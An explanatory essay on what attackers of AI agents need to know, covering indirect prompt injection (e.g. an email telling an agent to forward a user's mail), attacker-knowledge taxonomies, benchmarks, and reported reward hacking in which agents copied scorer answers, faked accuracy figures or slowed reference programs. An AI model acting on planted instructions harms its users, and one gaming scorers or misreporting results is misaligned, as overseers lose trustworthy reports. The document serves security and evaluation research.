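# What attackers of AI agents need to know, and what this means for defences that rely on secrecy

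## AI agents, how they are attacked, and the case against secret designs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool can be any software that the model operates by writing out a request, such as a mailbox search, a bank transfer or a command on a server. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) requires an agent to take in material from its surroundings, plan over several steps, call tools or run code, and update its state or memory according to what happened. A chatbot that only answers questions does not meet these requirements. Someone who misleads an agent can cause it to move money or delete files, whereas a misled chatbot only produces bad text.

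Attackers of AI agents differ widely in what they know. One may have a full copy of the model, while another may know only that a company lets an agent read its incoming mail. Security engineers have distrusted defences that rely on secrecy since long before language models existed, though it is natural for a company to hope that hiding the details will keep out the second kind of attacker. The engineers' reasons are easier to weigh once you understand how an agent works and where it is weak.

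### One sequence of text

An agent starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next as a loop. The agent may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about its next step. It then produces a tool call, a short text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result, as text, to everything that came before. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or hits a limit.

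Before each run, software joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request and all earlier tool results into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special markers show where each part begins and what kind of text it is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only these markers distinguish the operator's instructions from the contents of a web page. The model's architecture does not keep the two apart, whereas conventional secure software separates code from data by design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) draws this contrast, and treats role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

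Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread email. The agent calls the mailbox tool and gets back five messages. One is a bookshop's newsletter, which includes a sentence telling any software that summarises mail to list the newsletter first and mark it urgent. The user did not write that sentence and would not want the agent to act on it, but it appears in the same sequence as the user's own request, a few hundred tokens later, and is also phrased as a request. If the agent follows it, the bookshop has carried out an indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent will read so that the agent acts for whoever planted it. The damage here is a misleading summary. If the agent also had a tool for sending mail, the bookshop could have used the same method to ask it to forward the other four messages.

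A model might act on instructions in the newsletter, even though a marker labels it as a tool result, partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and whether a model follows one does not depend much on where it comes from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for the effect that the markers should have. They took passages of web text and wrapped each one, unchanged, in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the differences in activity that the markers caused.

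The team applied this classifier to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the passages of reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in the user's markers. The model's internal representation of who was speaking followed the style of the text and was largely unaffected by the markers. This was one conversation in one model, but the team found similar patterns in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through ordinary injections. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

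Users often want an agent to act on what it finds in a tool result. Someone who asks an agent to pay the attached bill expects it to take the amount and the account number from the bill, and a programmer may expect it to follow a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. Forbidding the agent to act on anything in a tool result would stop the attacks, but it would also rule out these tasks.

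Willison (2024), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, complains that people often confuse it with jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who usually wants the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. (There is also direct prompt injection, in which a user types text meant to override the operator's system prompt.) A jailbreaker can read the model's reply and try again a moment later, but someone who plants an email for an agent to read will usually see neither the user's request nor the agent's answer. The attacker also needs a more specific result. Hofer and colleagues note that an attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent makes particular tool calls with the right values, whereas a jailbreaker needs only text. For both reasons, an attacker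 using indirect injection has more reason than a jailbreaker to want information in advance.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Many of the experiments on agents used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a team chat on Slack, with 74 tools among them. Each simulation has a state, which in the office is an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of invented data. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting a day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same simulation, and each pair is a test case. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 cases, and the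 four simulations together have 629. Hofer and colleagues, who worked with AgentDojo two years later, put the number at over 900.

In each case the attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a short program inspects the state of the simulation. If the attacker's goal was a bank transfer, the program checks whether the transfer was made, so announcing a transfer without making it does not count as a success for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues use a program instead of a second language model because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it. Separate checks test whether the agent completed the user's task, with and without an attack. These checks are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero.

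A low attack success rate does not always mean that an agent is resistant, either. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak model may accept the planted instruction but fail to carry it out. One attack goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one or the other but never both, so the success rate for that goal was 0%. In the Slack simulation, attacks on the same model succeeded 92% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, and the figures can't be applied to present ones, but the spread shows that an average over a whole test suite depends heavily on which tasks it includes.

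AgentDojo is still in use, though it is dated in some respects. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results on it for 13 models from six providers. Wang and colleagues object that benchmarks from AgentDojo's period mostly state the whole task in the user's request, which makes any defence that works by discarding what the agent reads look more effective than it is. *StepGuard* (2026) pairs AgentDojo with a newer environment, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

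### The enemy knows the system

The classic argument against secret designs comes from military telegraphy. In January 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that the commanders of an army could use among themselves indefinitely. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to the tables, dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key. The French army then relied on a code dictionary, which he wanted it to give up. He argued that even without corrupt clerks, a system that depends on secrecy and is held by too many people could be compromised in any engagement in which one of them takes part. He wanted a method that the military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries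 could copy if they liked.

His third requirement, which receives much less attention, is that correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and change it whenever they wish. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, regard the part about changing the key as the forgotten companion of the famous principle. The second requirement makes little sense without it, because something has to be secret, and the army should be able to replace whatever that is. One of Kerckhoffs's sample keys is the word "Champigny". If the enemy learns it, the correspondents pick another word, whereas the loss of a code dictionary means new dictionaries for everyone. Kerckhoffs admitted that changing keys was hard in wartime. He called the freedom to do so a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign.

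Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) made the principle an explicit assumption. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, each with a probability of being used. The key selects the transformation that turns the message into a cryptogram. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", including all the transformations and their probabilities, but doesn't know which key was chosen. A system with only one key therefore provides no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended recipient.

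Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he gave two answers. The first was that this ignorance can be counted as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, there are at most three times as many possibilities as for the largest type alone. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another already has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so hiding the type of cipher adds very little. (A large number of keys is not enough to make a cipher secure. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to determine the key of such a cipher, because English is so regular.) His second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the designer must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

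Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017) was still teaching its design principles in *CSE 127* four decades later. Under "open design", Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Separating the mechanism from the keys lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering it, and lets a sceptical user check that it is adequate. They added that secrecy is not realistic for a widely distributed system. In a footnote, they recorded the opposing view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design can still make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk that someone will notice the attempt.

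It is safer to rely on a secret key than on a secret design because a key is harder to guess and easier to replace. A good key is chosen at random from an enormous set, so knowing how its owner thinks doesn't help an attacker guess it. A design is easier to guess because people tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. Employees and suppliers also know the design, the system's behaviour reveals parts of it, and replacing it may take months. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design, only that the system remain secure if the design gets out. This is harder to achieve for an agent than for a cipher, because an agent has no obvious key.

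Machine-learning researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a system's design. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the input would alter the output), and often knows the rest of the design too. A grey-box attacker knows part of the design, such as the model family or the list of tools. A black-box attacker sees only how the system responds to inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, which is also what Shannon assumed.

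Hofer and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle. They assume that the attacker knows an agent's prompt templates, tool descriptions and calling conventions, even in experiments where the attacker has no access to the weights, so their "black-box" attacker is ignorant only of the model's internals. Other papers use the term just as loosely, and readers can infer little from the label alone about what an attacker knew. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025 and classed 28 as black-box and 9 as white-box.

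## What an attacker may know, reach and observe

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that writes injections for a simulated agent and reworks the ones that fail. The attacker has no access to the model's weights or the system prompt, and it isn't told which defences the agent uses. It does get the user's request in advance and, after every attempt, a transcript with the agent's tool calls and their results. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 839 entrants, who had to make an email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. By contrast, the organisers told these entrants how the defences worked but showed them none of the assistant's output.

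Damianakis and Psounis call their attacker black-box, and several published definitions would give the contestants the same label. The label fits both because it doesn't distinguish between knowledge, access and feedback. Knowledge is what the attacker has found out about the model, its weights, the system prompt, the tools, the user's task, the logs and the defences. Access is where the attacker can put text that the agent will read. Feedback is what the attacker sees after an attempt, which may be a full transcript, a score, a yes or no, or nothing.

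Complaints about the term "black box" predate language-model agents. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them), points out that researchers use the term inconsistently and should state exactly what access they allow the attacker. Under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", it lists questions that would specify this access, such as whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm, can send test inputs, and sees anything beyond the final answer.

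### Knowledge, part by part

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, wrote an attacker's knowledge of a classifier as a list:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features the classifier uses, f the learning algorithm, and w the parameters that training produced. A hat over a letter means the attacker knows that part only roughly. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm, but has to collect similar data and train a substitute classifier on it, has the knowledge (D̂, X, f, ŵ).

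Other researchers had described the weakest attacker as having no knowledge. Biggio and Roli represented this attacker as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with a hat on every letter to show partial knowledge, because they did not believe that an attacker could know nothing. For example, anyone who attacks a malware detector has to know whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour when it runs. If it examines behaviour, adding instructions that never execute will make no difference.

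An agent needs a different list, because few attackers who plant an email care about the model's training data, while the tools matter a great deal to them. A suitable list would be (m, w, s, T, u, l, d), for the model's identity, its weights, the system prompt, the tools, the user's task, the logs and the defences. The LLMail contestants knew the defences (d) and most of the user's task (u). They knew what kind of arguments the email tool took but not its exact name, so they had only partial knowledge of the tools, written T̂.

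Hats are a crude notation because the same hat can mark a near-certainty or a wild guess. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) describes the attacker's knowledge more finely, as a set of models that the attacker knows to include the target. The set may contain only the target, or every network of some broad type. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, apply the same idea to software. Their analyst starts with every implementation that fits a program's public description, then uses each observation to rule out the implementations that could not have produced it. They call a flaw "necessary" if every remaining implementation has it, and "plausible" if at least one does. On this view, feedback helps an attacker to the extent that it rules out candidates.

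### Places to write, and what comes back

An LLMail contestant could write the subject and body of one email. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a test of agents and models against injections, the attacker can add text at a designated place in a document, message or tool result, but cannot delete or reorder existing text. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who publishes a tool on an open platform and so writes one of the tool descriptions the agent chooses from. In all three cases, what the attacker can write does not depend on how much the attacker knows.

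Knowledge can help an attacker use the access they have. At the harder levels of the LLMail contest, the assistant received only the ten emails that a search component ranked as most relevant to the user's question, so an email on the wrong subject never reached the model, however well written it was.

NIST divides black-box attacks on classifiers by the feedback the attacker gets. Score-based attackers see the model's confidence in its answers, while decision-based attackers see only the answers. Agents produce more kinds of feedback, and these can't all be ranked from least to most informative. For example, a transcript of tool calls and a table of token probabilities each contain information the other lacks. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may get very little feedback. A thief who emails an agent to ask for a bank transfer learns that the attack worked when the money arrives. If no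 money arrives, the thief can't tell whether the agent never opened the email, a filter removed it, or the model ignored it. LLMail contestants could tell these cases apart because the organisers reported on each stage separately.

The ability to send test inputs is a form of access, and the replies are feedback. NIST lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, separately from knowledge, but also mentions it when defining black-box attacks, which it treats as a level of knowledge.

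### Competing definitions

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a study of attacks that adapt to the defence, distinguishes one white-box setting and two black-box ones. In the first black-box setting, the attacker can send any input and sees the model's scores for the possible next tokens, while in the second the attacker sees only the text the model generates.

Wang and colleagues count the use of those scores, known as logits, as white-box access, and so do Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) in a survey of jailbreaks of agents. Different papers therefore put an attacker who has only the scores in different categories. The survey's own definitions are not quite consistent. Its taxonomy defines white-box attacks by access to the model's internals, but its threat model (the statement of what the attacker knows and can do) describes a white-box adversary as one with "access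 to model internals or defense information". Taken literally, the second definition would include anyone who has read about the defence.

Hofer and colleagues separate an attacker's access to the model from knowledge of the particular situation. Access is either white-box or black-box, as is usual. For knowledge, a "single-task" attacker knows the user's exact request and details such as file names and addresses, whereas a "task-universal" attacker prepares one text for many possible requests. Separating access from knowledge is an improvement, because an attacker can have the weights of a public model without knowing what its user will ask. However, Hofer and colleagues don't vary knowledge of the design, because they follow Kerckhoffs and assume that every attacker has it.

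Many attackers described as black-box know a lot. The attack generator in *On Task, Off Track* receives the user's request, the surrounding context, an accepted outcome and the criteria for judging success. The setting is black-box only in that the generator cannot see inside the model. Damianakis and Psounis also give their attacker a lot of knowledge. They call their assumptions "deliberately permissive" and say that a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and risks detection with each failed attempt. They chose a strong attacker to find weaknesses that remain once a model resists stock attacks, and they do not offer their success rates as estimates of real-world risk.

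"No-box" is a stricter label. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), which concerns image classifiers, assumes that the attacker cannot query the target and has no inside information about it. *Adversarial Example Games* also forbids queries, but its set of candidate models may contain only the target. In that case, a no-box attacker could know the model perfectly but be unable to test an attack on it beforehand.

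For agents, Shi and colleagues use the term for an attacker who cannot query the agent, read the other tools' descriptions, see the parameters of its model or search component, or see how users word their requests. This attacker still knows which task to target and has the platform's templates for describing a tool. Shi and colleagues prepared their attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses in place of the real one. With Llama-3.3-70B as the surrogate, GPT-4o, now an old model, picked the malicious tool in 96% of trials on one dataset. The attacker still had considerable access, because they could write directly into the list from which the agent picks its tools.

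Zhang and colleagues give their no-box analyst only a system's description. Their program, MCPSEC, read the names, descriptions and input formats of 177 tools on 20 widely used servers built to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It flagged 94 of the 95 tools that human evaluators confirmed as vulnerable. This figure does not account for false alarms, and the program is designed to keep doubtful cases. "Vulnerable" here means that an outsider's text can reach the model in usable form, whether or not a given model would obey it. Still, an attacker can read the same descriptions and seems to need little more to find where to insert text.

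### One attacker under each scheme

At the fourth level of LLMail, a contestant attacks an assistant that uses GPT-4o-mini. The user asks the assistant about the second-quarter budget, and the search component fetches ten emails. One contains a profit forecast, which the contestant has to make the assistant send to an outside address.

The contestant knows the topic of the request, how the search is set up, how the defences work and roughly what input the email tool takes. They do not have the weights, the system prompt, the tool's exact name or the forecast. They can write one email per attempt and make as many attempts as they like without penalty. After each attempt, they learn which stages the email passed, but they never see what the assistant wrote.

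| Scheme | Label for this contestant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Grey-box (limited knowledge) | Knows the kind of model and input, but not the parameters |
| NIST | Grey-box | Knows part of the design |
| Nasr and colleagues | None of the three; closest to black-box with generated text only | Can send inputs but sees no output |
| Hofer and colleagues | Black-box; between single-task and task-universal | Has no weights; knows the topic but not everything in the mailbox |
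| Wang and colleagues | Black-box | Has no access to the model's parameters |
| Mia and colleagues | Black-box by the taxonomy, white-box by the threat model | Has no model internals, but does have information about the defences |
| Shi and colleagues | Not no-box | Can try things on the target |

The contest also used Phi-3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Hofer and colleagues treat white-box access as the default for such models. Under that default, the same contestant, sending the same email and getting the same feedback, would become a white-box attacker when the organisers switched to Phi-3. Someone who sends a single email to a company's assistant and never hears back would be a no-box attacker.

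Counts of papers are of limited use because definitions vary. Wang and colleagues classed 28 of 37 papers as black-box, but they had no grey-box category, so "black-box" covered every attack that did not need the model's internals or its training data. Attackers in these 28 papers variously relied on generated text, numerical scores, yes-or-no signals, logs and the contents of an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues also included attacks on plain language models and on applications such as translators, not just on agents.

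*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of models that also take images, audio or video, does include a grey-box category between black-box and white-box. Of its 65 works, 36 are black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 mixed. Both surveys show what researchers chose to assume, so they are not evidence that real attackers know little about an agent's tools or task, or that an attacker who does know little will succeed.

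### Writing for a known or an unknown context

Suppose an attacker can plant a text x and wants the agent to take an action a. Let c be the context, meaning everything else in the agent's input, and let P(a | c, x) be the probability that the agent takes the action when its input combines c and x. An attacker who knows the context picks the text that makes this probability as large as possible:

x* = arg maxₓ P(a | c, x)

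An attacker who does not know the context has to think of the contexts that might arise, give each one a probability p(c), and maximise the average:

x* = arg maxₓ Σ p(c) · P(a | c, x), summed over the possible contexts c

Hofer and colleagues state both problems in slightly different notation. They maximise the probability of a chosen output, which stands in for the action, and write the second problem as a sum over sample cases, with equal weight for each. Shi and colleagues also average over invented versions of the user's request. They cannot test anything on the target, so they calculate this average on their surrogate. Their method therefore allows for many possible requests but relies on a single guess about the model.

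An attacker who knows what the user will request can succeed more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of the requests to an email agent are for summaries of the inbox and 30% are searches for an invoice. Text A works on 60% of the summaries and 10% of the searches, while text B works on 20% and 50%. An attacker who cannot tell which request is coming does best by planting A, which succeeds 45% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). An attacker who knows the request can plant A for summaries and B for searches, and will succeed 57% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%).

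If a third text, C, works on 55% of summaries and 55% of searches, the uninformed attacker can switch to it and succeed 55% of the time. The informed attacker uses A for summaries and C for searches, and succeeds 58.5% of the time. With C available, hiding the task lowers the attacker's success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, down from 12. How much hiding the task protects an agent therefore depends largely on whether some text works on nearly every task.

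Hofer and colleagues note that the information an attack needs, such as the format of a tool call or the name of a file, is usually in the agent's input already, which is a reason to expect such texts. The planted text can direct the model to use that information, so the attacker doesn't have to supply it. The LLMail contestant, for example, did not need to know the profit forecast, because the assistant would have it in one of the ten emails.

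### The gain from knowledge

The difference between the informed and uninformed attackers can serve as a general measure. Call it the gain from knowledge, a name and definition adopted here for comparing experiments and not a standard term in the field. For a fact k,

gain(k) = success rate of attackers who have k − success rate of attackers who lack k

with everything else equal: the agent, the goal, the access, the feedback, the number of attempts and the computing time. In the invented example, the gain from knowing the task is 12 points without text C and 3.5 points with it.

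Published results seldom allow this subtraction, because papers tend to change several things at once. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker could send queries, how detailed the replies were, and how much relevant data the attacker had and how good it was. Some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that had fewer resources. In one case, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared when Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogate models too.

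How much a fact helps an attacker depends partly on what else the attacker has. Knowing the names of an agent's tools helps little if the attacker also gets full transcripts, because the names appear in every tool call. Adding up the gains from separate facts would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

In principle, the gain from knowing more can't be negative, because an attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise assumes that a defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not the reverse. Measured gains can still be negative. Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to a setting where the classifier returns a confidence score with its top answer. Their attack beat the previous best for that setting, but did worse than an existing attack that saw only the answer, a case researchers had studied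 far more. If an experiment finds no gain from knowing some fact, the fact may be useless, or nobody may have worked out how to use it yet.

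## Reward hacking by agents and by those who attack them

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. The reward only stands in for what the designer wants. In CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Dario Pasquini, a researcher at RSAC Labs, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dust it picks up. The robot could drop its dust back on the floor and collect it again, earning a high reward without cleaning the house. Scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the designer meant it to capture is called reward hacking. Researchers also use the term for agents that game a benchmark's score, even when no training takes place.

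In reward poisoning, an outside attacker changes a system's rewards, or the environment that produces them, while the system is learning. In adversarial reward-hacking, an outside attacker plants a false shortcut where an agent already in use will find it. An agent that games its own score is already inside the system and can look around to learn what will work, but an outsider needs some other way to learn this.

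### Agents that game their own scores

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a command line, a Python interpreter and tasks such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs. The system prompt did not mention cheating or oversight. Thaman did not deliberately add weaknesses, but kept scoring files close to the agent's working folder, as is common practice.

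In one task, agents had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the task folder, found a file that belonged to the scorer, and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Neither agent had prior information about the weakness it exploited.

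The share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took about 23 tool calls to solve honestly, instead of 12. Rates rose for all 13 models, to 22.3% for R1-Zero and between 1% and 2% for the two Claude models, although increases that small could be chance for any single model. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first where the scorer used hidden data and agents could not check their own work. Hiding the test data therefore did not discourage cheating, and Thaman thinks losing the ability to check made shortcuts more attractive. Stricter checks and less access to files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success.

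Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models and planted real answers. They copied the reference solutions and tests for 89 command-line tasks into a folder called "admin", recorded every access, and varied how much the agents' instructions revealed about the shortcut. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent accessed the planted files.

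| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Warned of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The figures for runs without a warning are hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the wording they print only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The runs with an explicit ban are better evidence of misconduct. In one, after running the programs in the forbidden folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban might cover only reading them.

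Specific bans worked much better than vague warnings, but the designer, who is the defender here, can only ban shortcuts they know about. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the vague warning as the most realistic condition.

Reward hacking rates also depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models, all except Gemini, on two other coding benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. Prompting agents to avoid strategies that would not generalise lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

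### How much it helps to read the scoring code

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to cheat but did not show them the scoring code. The agents still beat the scorer on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%). Many of the tricks were simple, such as replacing a program with a script that prints the expected output.

Agents that could read the code found further flaws. KernelBench, for example, tests agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. An agent that read this formula saw that slowing down the reference would also raise the score. It located the reference program in memory, gave it useless work, and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Agents with the code managed this trick twice, but none of the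 49 attempts without the code used it. These counts don't cleanly measure how much reading the code helped, because the agents with the code were attacking a scorer that another agent repaired between rounds.

Zhong and colleagues found that patches to the KernelBench scorer worked better when the agent searching for flaws could read the scorer's code, even against attackers that could not. They had one agent attack the scorer and another patch each flaw it found, then tested the patched scorer against stronger models that could not see the code. When the first agent had not seen the code either, the patched scorer still let through 20% of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% by Claude Opus 4.7. When the first agent had read the code, the patched scorer let through 0% of attacks by either model.

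### What the 69% in BenchShield means

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs it labelled, or 69%. These runs were assembled to study cheating, so the figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in general. Zheng and colleagues selected them, all with complete records, from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 had run on its tasks supplied 383 of the 456, and the other two benchmarks supplied only 73, although they accounted for almost all of the 31,000. The selection mixes exploits that agents found unprompted with exploits that someone elicited, and the paper does not give the proportions. Terminal-Bench includes trial runs by agents in its review of new tasks, and Zhong and colleagues report that the audit of version 2.0 used an agent whose job was to look for exploits.

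The BenchShield collection is more useful for showing how exploits develop. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, probably because the answers in those tests were in a labelled folder, whereas many of the BenchShield exploits took more work to discover.

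In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. The scorer ran in a separate environment that they could not alter, but this did not protect the hidden answers, which were also in the task's public repository. One agent found the repository online, downloaded the answers and submitted groups copied from them. It received full marks, as did an agent that had done the work honestly.

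An agent can also learn a trick from another agent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they regularly cheated on coding tests, then gave some of their passing programs to other models as examples. With ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions on different tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The examples contained the weakness, so the receiving models did not have to discover it, and no outside attacker was involved. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate suggests that knowing a trick isn't enough to make a model use it.

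### Scorers that are language models

Some benchmarks use a language model as a judge to mark answers. The judge receives an agent's answer in the same text as its marking instructions, so the answer can include a prompt injection intended to influence the mark. BenchJack, a program that scans benchmarks for flaws, has a category for judges that receive such text unfiltered.

Anyone who writes such text needs to know that a language model does the marking, but may not need to know which one. As with hiding the user's task, keeping the judge's identity secret gives little protection if one phrase raises the marks most judges give, and more if each judge has its own weaknesses. BenchJack's category doesn't show which is true, because it identifies judges with unprotected input but doesn't measure how well one phrase works across them.

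Judges also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task description, transcript and result of 40 runs and asked whether each contained reward hacking. Its answers were correct about 36% of the time, missing most of the real cases and flagging most of the runs without reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues also used a language model to confirm their exploits, but they checked the first 49 environments by hand and found no false positives.

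### Poisoned rewards and simulators

An outsider who poisons rewards wants a learning system to adopt a particular policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in each state. Earlier attacks mostly assumed that the attacker knew the environment, the learning algorithm or both. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, assumed knowledge of neither. Their attacker faces L learners in turn, each of which takes T steps. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can replace any reward r with another value r′ before the learner receives it. The cost of the attack is the average, over all steps, of

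|r − r′| + λ · 1[the learner departs from the target policy]

The first part penalises changes to the reward, and the second adds a penalty λ whenever the learner doesn't do what the attacker wants.

An attacker who knows the environment leaves the rewards for the desired actions alone and lowers the others just enough to make the target policy the best one. A competent learner soon follows that policy, after which the attacker rarely has to change anything. Let Δ* be the largest reduction needed, and S the maximum number of steps on which a learner still chooses clearly inferior actions. The informed attacker's cost is then at most

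(Δ* + λ) · S/T

For the learners that Rakhsha and colleagues consider, S grows more slowly than T, so this cost approaches zero over a long run.

The uninformed attacker starts by giving the first few learners rewards of 0 or 1 at random. No action is better than any other under these rewards, but a learner can't establish that without trying them all. The attacker watches and records how the environment responds. From these records, the attacker works out a set of environments that could have produced them, then chooses reductions large enough to work in every one. With high probability, the cost is at most

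(k₀/L) · C + (Δ* + λ + m) · S/T

where k₀ is the maximum number of learners used for exploration and C is the cost per step of that phase. The price of ignorance is therefore the whole first term, plus a margin m in the second. The attacker chooses m, but a smaller margin takes longer exploration. When m is already small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. Since k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, the exploration cost becomes negligible when there are many learners, though it may be most of the bill when there are few.

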